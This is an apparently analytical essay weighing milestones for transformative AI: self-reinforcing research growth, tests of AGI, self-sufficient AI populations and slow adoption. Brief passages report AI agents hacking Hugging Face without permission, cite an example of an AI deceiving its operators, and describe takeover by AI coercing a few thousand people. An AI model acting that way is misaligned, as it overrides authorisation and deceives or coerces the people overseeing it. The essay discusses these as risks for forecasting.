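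80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which AI is still far from doing most jobs but is especially good at coding and AI research. Ten million digital researchers improve algorithms in a data centre while daily life changes little. Less than a year later, there are 300 million of them, all smarter than people, and they start to work on chips, robots and science. A forecaster who was waiting for AI that could do most jobs would have had no warning of this growth.

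Self-reinforcing growth might not need a single broadly capable system. In 2017, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested to Everitt and colleagues that a research process could become superhumanly intelligent as AI tools took over more and more of it, even if none of those tools pursued goals of its own.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI research will be among the first jobs to be automated. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If the remaining work requires broad human judgement, AI progress will become self-reinforcing only when AI is nearly general, and the two milestones will arrive close together, as in Good's account.

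### Time to react

Suppose that every three years, at today's pace, AI gains an ability that calls for new laws or defences. At ten times the pace, it gains one about every three and a half months, but a parliament still takes just as long to pass each law. Reaching the growth milestone would warn people that lawmakers will have less time to respond to each new ability, whereas reaching AGI would not, because AI could reach human level at any pace.

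The tenfold figure comes from Chan and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill had estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. The tenfold figure rests on two big assumptions, that r would stay that high after full automation and that nothing else would hold progress back. If both held, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. 80,000 Hours reports an earlier, more modest estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a co-author of the paper, that one year would most likely bring three years of progress, and possibly ten.

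Faster progress is most dangerous when the response to it doesn't speed up too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) warns that AI might speed up capability development more than safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence might speed up together.

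Political institutions may be the slowest to respond. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said companies may need to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

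Burtsev's scenarios support part of this argument, since the time between AGI and artificial superintelligence in them depends mostly on the strength of the feedback. But neither the date when the feedback passes the threshold nor the date of AGI is much help in estimating that time. Forecasters who care about reaction time should track how strong the feedback is, as well as whether it has passed the threshold.

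Many experts doubt that AI would become vastly more capable than people soon after AGI. 80,000 Hours reports that they put the chance of this happening within two years at 10%, though it thinks that estimate is too low.

### A lead that lasts

The first to cross the threshold may also pull ahead of everyone else. If two laboratories follow the same path four months apart, the leader is ahead by four months' progress at today's pace. (Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.) Once the leader has spent four months moving ten times as fast, its lead equals 40 months of progress at today's pace, although the other laboratory is still only four months behind. If AI reached human level without accelerating, the same delay would amount to no more progress than it does now.

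Such a gap could be very valuable. 80,000 Hours suggests that a single company could end up with 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of today's entire scientific community. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might strike first.

A large lead may not last, though. In the example, the second laboratory reaches the same point four months later, and the gap shrinks again when progress slows. To make its lead last, the first laboratory would have to use those months to gain an advantage that the second can't erase by catching up, such as military superiority. Improvements also spread between companies, and Chan and colleagues think this could help preserve checks on power.

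### Rates instead of definitions

People can measure how fast AI is improving without agreeing on what intelligence is. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making companies report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. To estimate r better, researchers would also need companies to disclose how they divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI that does research.

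Walsh objected to this too, because growth that looks exponential on one scale can look linear on another, such as a logarithmic one. This is a serious problem for many benchmark scores, since nobody knows whether going from 40 to 50 is as large a gain as going from 80 to 90. It is less serious for costs. If the cost of a task halves in twelve months, then in eight, then in five, progress is accelerating even on a logarithmic scale. But this works only for tasks that AI can already do, because a task that no system could do last year has no earlier cost to compare with.

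People also have to agree on what they are measuring. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that leading developers believed they had reached the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Less than seven weeks later, Scribner wrote in the same outlet, "We're not there yet" (*What "RSI" means*, 2026). Both can be right, because Scribner meant a loop without human guidance. "When will we reach RSI?" is no clearer than "When will we reach AGI?" unless the person asking names a condition as exact as r above 1.

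Even an exact condition is of limited use if nobody can check it. Chan and colleagues admit that the estimates of r are based on limited data and stylised models. Much of the data that would improve these estimates exists only inside AI companies, which could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Outsiders can at least test a released model for generality.

### What the holders stand to gain

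Several of the people who hold this view work for those same companies. Pachocki is at OpenAI and Clark is at Anthropic. Among their co-authors, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the economist Anton Korinek lists Anthropic as one of his affiliations. The Greek news site InfoCom reports in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) that the company authors signed the paper in a personal capacity, but they still have an interest in how people see their employers' products.

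Amodei's position has drawn the most suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow down, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Alberto, in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers dismissed Amodei's first essay as a marketing ploy. A product that is about to start improving itself does sound like a good investment, and a slowdown that binds everyone could protect whoever is ahead. But it would also cost Anthropic sales, and Amodei says the company has often given up revenue for its mission.

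At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants discussed whether AI's role in research was a step towards full automation, as some observers believe, or a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Hinton and Bengio list no AI company among their affiliations, so commercial motives can't explain all of the support for this milestone. Commercial motives matter more for factual claims that outsiders can't easily verify, such as Amodei's statement that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic lends some support to that statement.

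## The case for human-level generality as the milestone

AI changes the rest of the world only when it does something outside AI companies, however fast research moves inside them. People who favour human-level generality as the milestone therefore focus on what AI can do rather than how quickly it is improving. Researchers at Google DeepMind have worked hardest on making generality testable, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has made the economic case for breadth.

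### Breadth and economic growth

Transforming an economy means replacing or multiplying its labour, and most labour isn't research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private and public research and development (R&D) each contributed about 0.2 percentage points, together about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from such things as better management and learning on the job.

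AI that can do most kinds of work could raise output much more than AI that only automates R&D. In the US, 1% more labour adds about 0.6% to output, which Epoch AI thinks is around five times what 1% more R&D adds. Automating all R&D and nothing else would raise annual growth by at least a few percentage points, but automating labour broadly might make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today.

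These figures are limited because no R&D in those decades produced workers. If AI research leads to systems that can do most jobs, the growth from broad automation is also a result of R&D. So the figures show that most of the economic effect of self-reinforcing AI research would have to come through AI that can do many kinds of work, not that such research is unimportant.

Epoch AI also argues that AI will need broad abilities before it can fully automate research. It judged that AI could do only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job by abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The remaining eight include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI could do the whole job, it could probably do most other jobs too. But AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples, so medical science is a poor guide to how much breadth AI research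 requires.

Breadth isn't sufficient either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary innovations. Even a forecaster who knew exactly when AGI would arrive would have to guess how long these processes would take.

### Improving only what can be scored

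Self-improvement has already produced superhuman AI that was useless outside its own field. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any data from human games. It played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the earlier versions that had beaten the world's best players, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts. Go's rules settle who won, so every game gave the program a clear signal of what worked, but this training improved only its ability to win at Go.

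A loop in AI research could have the same limitation on a larger scale. It would improve whatever its tests measured, such as working code or correct proofs, and might do little for teaching or diplomacy. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe an "Evaluation Problem". Nobody knows how to build feedback that measures general intelligence, still works above human level and can expand as fast as the AI improves. Without such feedback, they warn, self-improvement may stall or degenerate. AI could help by writing new tests and assisting human judges, but that doesn't yet make the tests general.

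Companies may also choose to neglect other skills. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that for a year or two, public models will perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because the most talented people will be working on abilities that speed up that research. Teachers and fiction writers would then experience automation more abruptly than researchers.

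That forecast also supports the growth milestone. If the neglected abilities are within reach and arrive suddenly a year or two later, the loop gives early warning of them. The argument for generality is stronger if the abilities are missing because nobody can score them, since more research effort might not bring them closer.

### Change without acceleration

AI could become cheap enough to transform the world without its progress accelerating. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year, because hardware gets about 1.5 times as cost-effective and software about three times as efficient. At that rate, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the work today's best systems can do becomes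 a commodity, even if AI gains no new abilities.

Suppose the first AGI needs $10,000 of computing to do an hour of a professional's work. If that cost falls fourfold every year, it will be about $10 after five years, and most employers of professionals would have a strong reason to switch to AGI. The cost falls by the same percentage every year, so the process isn't accelerating in the economists' sense.

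Costs might fall more slowly if useful work required ever larger models, for instance because cyber attackers and defenders kept outspending each other. The estimate also supports generality as the milestone less than it might seem to, because Cognitive Industrialization doesn't require AGI. If today's uneven systems can automate a large part of office work, much of the change could come before AI matches people at everything.

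Loss of control is the other danger that might not depend on acceleration. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them in pursuit of a goal they specified badly. Breadth matters because people can often contain a narrow system by using abilities it lacks. For example, a chemistry program that can't write a persuasive email will have trouble convincing anyone to give it access to a laboratory.

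However, Morris and colleagues don't expect these dangers at ordinary human level. They associate mass job losses with AI that matches the top 10% of skilled adults, and most concerns about extreme risks with AI that matches the top 1%. AI that matches the median adult would therefore come before either, but how long before depends on the pace of progress, which the growth milestone concerns. A serious loss of control also doesn't require generality, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't match people at everything.

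### A milestone people can picture

Far more people can picture a machine with human-level generality than can picture the economists' growth threshold, which depends on several elasticities (an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%). Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites two concrete descriptions of such a machine. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Under a later test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has achieved AGI when it can walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. A voter or a member of parliament can imagine these machines and ask what they would do to their town.

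Morris and colleagues defend the term AGI on similar grounds, arguing that it helps people communicate clearly because both technologists and the public use it. But they think 100 experts would give 100 related but different definitions. Minsky's machine can grease a car, for example, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *Scientific American* that common definitions stopped including physical tasks when robots kept struggling to handle objects. Another problem is that definitions based on work can include ordinary machines. *AGI Defined*, a newsletter article, notes that OpenAI's definition would have applied to the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when 70% of the world's work was in agriculture.

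### Tests of generality

Morris and colleagues try to make the term AGI more exact by rating AI on two scales. Performance is how well the AI does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at a given level of performance. A "Competent" AGI would perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI would reach the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" AGI the 99th. They think many existing definitions of AGI probably fit "Competent" best, but OpenAI's is closer to "Virtuoso". They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 one level below "Competent".

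The levels cover learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical work or whether anyone uses the system. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or specify how many a system has to pass, though they expect the required share to be very high and probably below 100%. Showing that a system isn't an AGI is much easier, because a tester only has to find several things that people can typically do and the system can't.

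Google DeepMind later proposed a way to take the measurements. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, learning, reasoning, social cognition, and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). The AI takes tests it can't have seen in training, and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile shows the percentage of those adults the AI outperforms in each faculty.

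This approach leaves out response speed, the AI's willingness to take risks, and its performance in actual jobs. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems. They consider existing tests inadequate for profiling real systems, especially on attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores real systems against that standard. The ten abilities it scores come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped almost all major individual intelligence tests since around 2000. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

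| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got the maximum score in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper doesn't cover later models, so GPT-5's overall score of 57 isn't an estimate of how general AI was in late 2026.

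The total also depends on how one combines the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and compares different ways of averaging. A system could reach 90 on an ordinary average without remembering anything new from one day to the next. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its overall score to zero.

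*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits this kind of test with a precise comparison group and a century of test construction. But it adds that the theory doesn't settle how to weight the abilities. With equal weights, auditory processing, which includes keeping a beat and judging music, counts as much as reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and specialised professional know-how from their score, which they say doesn't directly predict automation. This is a serious drawback in a milestone for transformative AI, because an AI with the mind of a bright new graduate could score 100 and still be unable to do any professional's job.

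The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* ties its definition of AGI much more closely to the economy. To qualify, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Professionals' 2025 performance is the baseline, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better with AI's help.

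This definition leaves out physical work, anything without economic value, and whether employers adopt the system. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median answer was 80%, and the median date, if it happens, was 2050.

The same system can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose an AI outperforms professionals in every office job but can't store new memories, so it relies on written notes of everything that happened before. It could meet the institute's standard yet fail the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

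### Self-improvement as one route among several

The DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* uses AGI as the reference point for everything that comes later. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent" level in DeepMind's earlier scheme. They set a far higher standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

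They describe four routes from one to the other:

- Scaling, which means continuing to increase computing power, model size and data.
- A new paradigm, such as a completely different architecture or training method.
- Collectives of many AGIs that achieve more together than any one of them could, as people do in companies.
- Recursive self-improvement.

The routes to superintelligence can run in parallel and reinforce each other. Scaling alone could take AI a long way, since cheaper hardware, growing investment and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. At that rate, it would grow 10 billion times larger in a decade. Genewein and colleagues think that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running far faster than a person, would arguably amount to superintelligence even if none was individually cleverer than a person. If they're right,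 a forecaster who watches only for self-reinforcing research might miss the arrival of superintelligence.

Of the four routes, only scaling has a track record that forecasters can fit models to. Self-improvement has no historical precedent. According to the report, the growth it leads to could keep accelerating, die out quickly, or fall anywhere in between.

The report still gives limited support to AGI as the milestone. Genewein and colleagues accept that weak forms of self-improvement are probably already under way, before AGI. They also doubt that human-level AGI would transform society in a single step, and think a series of transformative changes across science and technology is more likely if progress keeps accelerating. They treat AGI as a convenient starting point for measurement, which is a weaker claim than that the world changes when it arrives. Shane Legg, who helped popularize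 the term AGI, co-wrote this report and both DeepMind papers on measuring generality.

### The last missing ability

The main objection to AGI as a milestone is that AI gains abilities at different times, so the date of AGI depends on whichever ability comes last. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI might automate large parts of the economy before it can fold clothes, and there is "no clear finish line". The paper recommends watching for specific dangerous abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

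Most of the tests above exclude physical tasks, so folding clothes wouldn't delay AGI under those definitions. But mental work still could. The Forecasting Research Institute requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years after AI had taken over all the others.

Defenders of the milestone can reply that the last missing ability may also be what limits the economic effect. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. If people still have to do those tasks, their time becomes the limit. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when part of it can't. If a fifth of knowledge work has to stay human,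 output per person can rise at most fivefold, even if AI does the rest instantly and for free. The limit is tenfold if a tenth has to stay human, and fiftyfold if a fiftieth does. The last few abilities would then matter more than all the earlier ones, and the biggest economic effects would come at about the same time as AGI.

This reply is stronger when the missing ability is one that most jobs require. An AI that couldn't remember what it learned last week would be held back in nearly every job. But few jobs require a sense of rhythm, so an AI without one could fail a test of generality and still transform the economy.

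Even a limited gain, such as a tenfold rise in what each knowledge worker produces, could be transformative, and it could happen while AI still failed some tests of generality. The institute's standard allows AI to fail 10% of the tasks in each occupation. If humans still have to do those tasks, and they take up a tenth of working time, even AI that meets the standard can raise output per person at most tenfold.

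Nobody knows how much of the work people have to do themselves. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that the published estimates come from studies of how people currently spend their time, and that none measures the minimum human time the work requires.

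## The case for a different milestone, or for none

Another candidate milestone is reached only when AI could keep running even if all the people who maintain it disappeared, so how much work humans must still do matters even more here. Other writers see no need for a replacement milestone. Some expect AI research to pass the growth threshold without anyone noticing, and others think we can't tell from any event inside a laboratory when the rest of the world will change.

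### AI that would outlive us

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes that forecasters predict when there will be an AI population that could go on surviving, copying itself and growing if every human died. The population includes the chips the AI runs on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and repair that industry. At first it could grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power plants to run them.

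Cotra chose this event partly because she thinks the term AGI has become too vague to argue about. When she wrote in January 2026, some people claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed, since the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't find the dispute very interesting. Two people can agree that AI will soon do "virtually all" cognitive tasks and still picture completely different futures. That is harder if they agree that AIs will soon be able to keep the power plants running without any humans. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and she expects many of those who say AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd.

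She also wanted a milestone directly linked to the danger she studies, AI taking over the world. AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would soon stop working too, so self-sufficiency has to come before that kind of extinction.

Self-sufficiency is harder than AGI in some ways and easier in others. It requires mining, building and repairing, which most definitions of AGI leave out, but an AI population that was very bad at paediatrics or stand-up comedy could still qualify. It also depends on deployment, so the milestone would not have been reached if AI could run every power plant but people still ran them. Cotra thinks this is an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate its own supply chain within a couple of years of being able to.

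Self-sufficiency doesn't require accelerating progress either. A population of machines that grew by 1% a year for centuries would meet the definition even if its research kept slowing down. Self-sufficiency does have a threshold, as a uranium pile does, because the machines have to build at least as many machines as wear out. But this threshold concerns the number of copies rather than improvements to them. Cotra expects such a population to improve itself rapidly as well, and leaves this out only to keep the definition minimal. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) places "self-sustaining AI" after recursive self-improvement and thinks its date depends on humanoid robots.

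In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how soon this could happen. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Six years before the debate, he watched robots from the company Starship deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

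Humanoid robots have much further to go. Lee points to their clumsy hands, short battery life and frequent repairs, and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and that their AI probably limits them more than their hardware does, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars.

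The number of working robots depends heavily on repairs, as a rough calculation shows. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years. That may be enough for Cotra, who thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but it is far too few for Lee. The total also assumes that the robots last. If each one wears out after a year, only about 5 million will be working in the tenth year. If each lasts a week, only about 100,000 will be.

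Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is so profitable, and that more intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. This is plausible for chip factories, but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers they depend on, where automation is less profitable. For those suppliers, Cotra's argument relies on general-purpose robots.

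The bigger problem with self-sufficiency as a milestone is that it comes too late. An economy that could run without people would already have been transformed. Cotra, who calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone", accepts that AI might take over the world while people still did key physical jobs for it.

Cotra proposes tracking how many people the AI population still needs. She guesses that today it needs tens of millions. If that fell to a few thousand, AI could get by with a small group of people it had coerced or won over, giving them instructions through earpieces. Lee agrees that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before it could do without people, but he thinks it would need far more than thousands of them, because a mine in Chile that needs a person for only 1% of the work still needs that person to be in Chile. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply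 chain and count the people it would require.

### Passing the threshold unnoticed

Counting the people AI still needs tracks a gradual decline instead of a single event. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a similar view of the growth threshold in a 2022 exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The exchange began when Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, defended MIRI's long interest in the subject. They wrote that MIRI had used the recursive self-improvement argument mainly to answer people who thought AI could never far surpass humans, or that growth would carry on as usual if it did. They still thought the argument was correct, but had come to believe AI might do drastic things before it did much to improve itself. One reviewer of the post objected that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving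 "seed AI", so the idea had been more than a way to answer skeptics.

Christiano agreed that AI would improve AI. What he doubted was the importance of k, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, passing 1. He understood MIRI's story roughly like this:

1. Early AI can improve some parts of its own design. It makes rapid gains there and then runs out of them, because people still have to do the rest.
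2. Eventually AI can improve enough parts that its gains feed further gains without human effort. A single innovation might be enough to take it over the line.
3. Before that moment, people do most of the research and the world looks much as it does today. Afterwards progress is very fast by human standards, and other companies can't copy it.

Christiano sees improving AI as one job among others, so he expects AI to overtake people at it around the same time as at other jobs. He guessed that AI would be superhuman at 15 to 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, though he admitted he had made up that range. Within research, too, AI would take over some parts while people still added value in others. Progress would therefore speed up over years, with companies sharing improvements much as they do now. In this story, k is above 1 well before anything dramatic happens, while AI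 is still improving slowly relative to human abilities.

Burtsev's model supports Christiano on one point. If the reproduction number, R, rises smoothly through 1, the pace of research is momentarily constant at the crossing, so an observer would see no jump there.

Soares didn't really defend k as the threshold. He said self-improvement wasn't central to his view, and that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps confused it with other thresholds in the past. He still expected a sharp threshold, like whatever separated people from chimpanzees. Evolution pushed our ancestors past some point, after which a different process drove most of the gains. Another participant added that people never evolved separate mental machinery for astrophysics and biotechnology, yet both fields appeared within a few centuries. AI that can do one science might therefore soon be able to do them all, which is an argument for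 watching generality more than growth.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for sudden jumps was Go, where programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing any human in about two years. This didn't require any AI to redesign itself. But few teams were working on Go, and in a field where many companies compete, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse version first. Christiano made much the same point about AI research, arguing that AI will develop new methods slightly faster than people do before it develops them radically faster.

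Anthropic's account of its own work fits this so far. Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then took snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files.

However, a smooth rise in AI's share of the work doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in speed. Suppose AI does its share of research instantly, nothing else is a bottleneck, and the share grows by one percentage point a month. Going from 50% to 90% takes 40 months and raises the speed of research from twice to ten times what people could manage alone. The next nine months raise it to 100 times. Christiano's view is more likely to hold if the last tasks are the hardest to automate, so that the share rises more slowly near the end, or if a shortage of computing power limits the speed.

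His view also led to a testable prediction. By the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, he expected similar systems to produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median of about $1 trillion. He thought benchmark scores would still be a meaningful measure of the pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to a doubling, although it covers only one company and AI isn't responsible for all of the speedup. The prediction is therefore nearly due, but checking it requires an estimate of what AI is worth outside research.

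AI capability can rise gradually, without a jump, and still pass clear markers. Ajeya Cotra suggests "parity", the point at which removing the AIs from a field would slow it down more than removing all the people. A much later marker is the point at which human help would only hinder work toward any physical goal an outsider could check, from mining ore to launching a rocket.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether speed inside AI companies matters much to anyone else. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can still have large effects. Narayanan has since described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, the standard in this debate, but he doesn't think an event in a laboratory will mark its arrival.

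Treating AGI as a milestone for transformative AI is "seductive but misguided", according to a line quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* explains why by comparing AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and because it affected the world immediately. *AGI is not a milestone* predicts that neither will be true of AGI. It argues that no level of capability has special significance, and that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

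Definitions based on economic impact don't help, because whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on what we let it do as well as on what it can do. For instance, it can't replace a medical researcher if nobody allows it to run large experiments on patients.

Their main argument is that adoption takes a long time. In a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan used the example of electric factories. Owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop the approach that worked, bringing power to wherever workers needed it and rearranging the factory around an assembly line. He thinks AI has to go through the same four stages everywhere: better models, useful products, early adoption, and finally the reorganisation of work,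 which takes decades and has barely begun.

Software engineering, which adopted AI early, shows one obstacle. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. If so, making that part instantaneous would raise an engineer's output by at most half. Reliability is another obstacle. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Derek Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay, cites the AI researcher François Chollet's remark that AI could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish.

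The argument is weakest for AI research itself, because an AI company can use a new model there on the day it finishes training, without waiting for a hospital or a factory to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research has bottlenecks of its own, such as computing power, the collection of real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. These may slow self-reinforcing growth, but they differ from the bottlenecks that slowed the adoption of electricity, so we can learn little about them from the history of factories.

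Some harms can also occur without adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI, from power, which people give it by letting it act in the world. They think companies will have good business reasons to supervise AI, and that regulation can give them more. But nobody at OpenAI decided to let its agents attack Hugging Face, so people have less control over an AI's power than the distinction implies.

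*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* also objects that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI advisers, and that it is hard to see how such advisers would fall far short of AGI. He could accept this and keep most of his position, since he denies only that reaching AGI would be an important event.

Recursive self-improvement is a harder case for him. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, had earlier quoted him as saying that even this would not be an exception to slow adoption. But in 2025 he and Kapoor admitted that they might be wrong, and that it could speed up AI research without limit and cause some sudden effects. They therefore considered early-warning systems for it important. They added that definitions of AGI don't capture recursive self-improvement.

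By July 2026 Narayanan had made his whole theory conditional on that possibility, telling the conference that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes the companies' plans seriously and thinks they can achieve self-improvement in the lab, but he isn't worried about it. He says it could range from "glorified hyperparameter search" (an automated search for better settings) to replacing the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. He expects near-term systems to improve speed and efficiency but not creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

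Narayanan treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate dimensions, none of which implies another. A lab could achieve recursive self-improvement with no immediate effect on jobs. The economic transformation would come over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving today, as people made existing ones reliable and built them into their work. Clinical trials, his example of a limit that no lab can remove, may require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

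Even so, he and Kapoor ask for early warning of recursive self-improvement but not of AGI. This is a substantial concession to the case for the growth threshold, since they reject milestones.

### No threshold, or one that doesn't matter

People can reject a milestone because no distinct threshold exists or because reaching it would change little. Narayanan and Kapoor reject AGI as a milestone for both reasons. They see no special level of capability, and they would expect adoption to take decades after AI reached whichever level a company chose to call AGI.

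None of these writers flatly denies that a growth threshold exists. Christiano thinks AI research crosses it early and that little changes when it does. Narayanan thinks crossing it might matter a great deal inside AI companies but much less everywhere else for a long time. Soares expects a sharp threshold but doubts that it is the growth threshold. Cotra also believes in thresholds, and picked self-sufficiency because it reveals more about what people expect and about the risk of extinction.

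Different evidence would count against each of these positions. A better test of generality might show where AGI begins, but it wouldn't make hospitals adopt AI any faster. Christiano would be wrong if AI went from barely helping with research to multiplying the speed of research, without a gradual rise in between. A jump in research speed that reached ordinary workplaces within a year or two would prove Narayanan wrong. If both are right, research will speed up gradually and the economy will follow even more slowly. A forecaster who knew the date of either milestone would still have to estimate both rates.

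## Whether AI research can sustain itself before AI is general

If self-reinforcing growth requires AI with every research skill, the two milestones will nearly coincide. But if the growth can sustain itself while people still do part of the research, it could start long before AI is general.

### A model in which people never drop out

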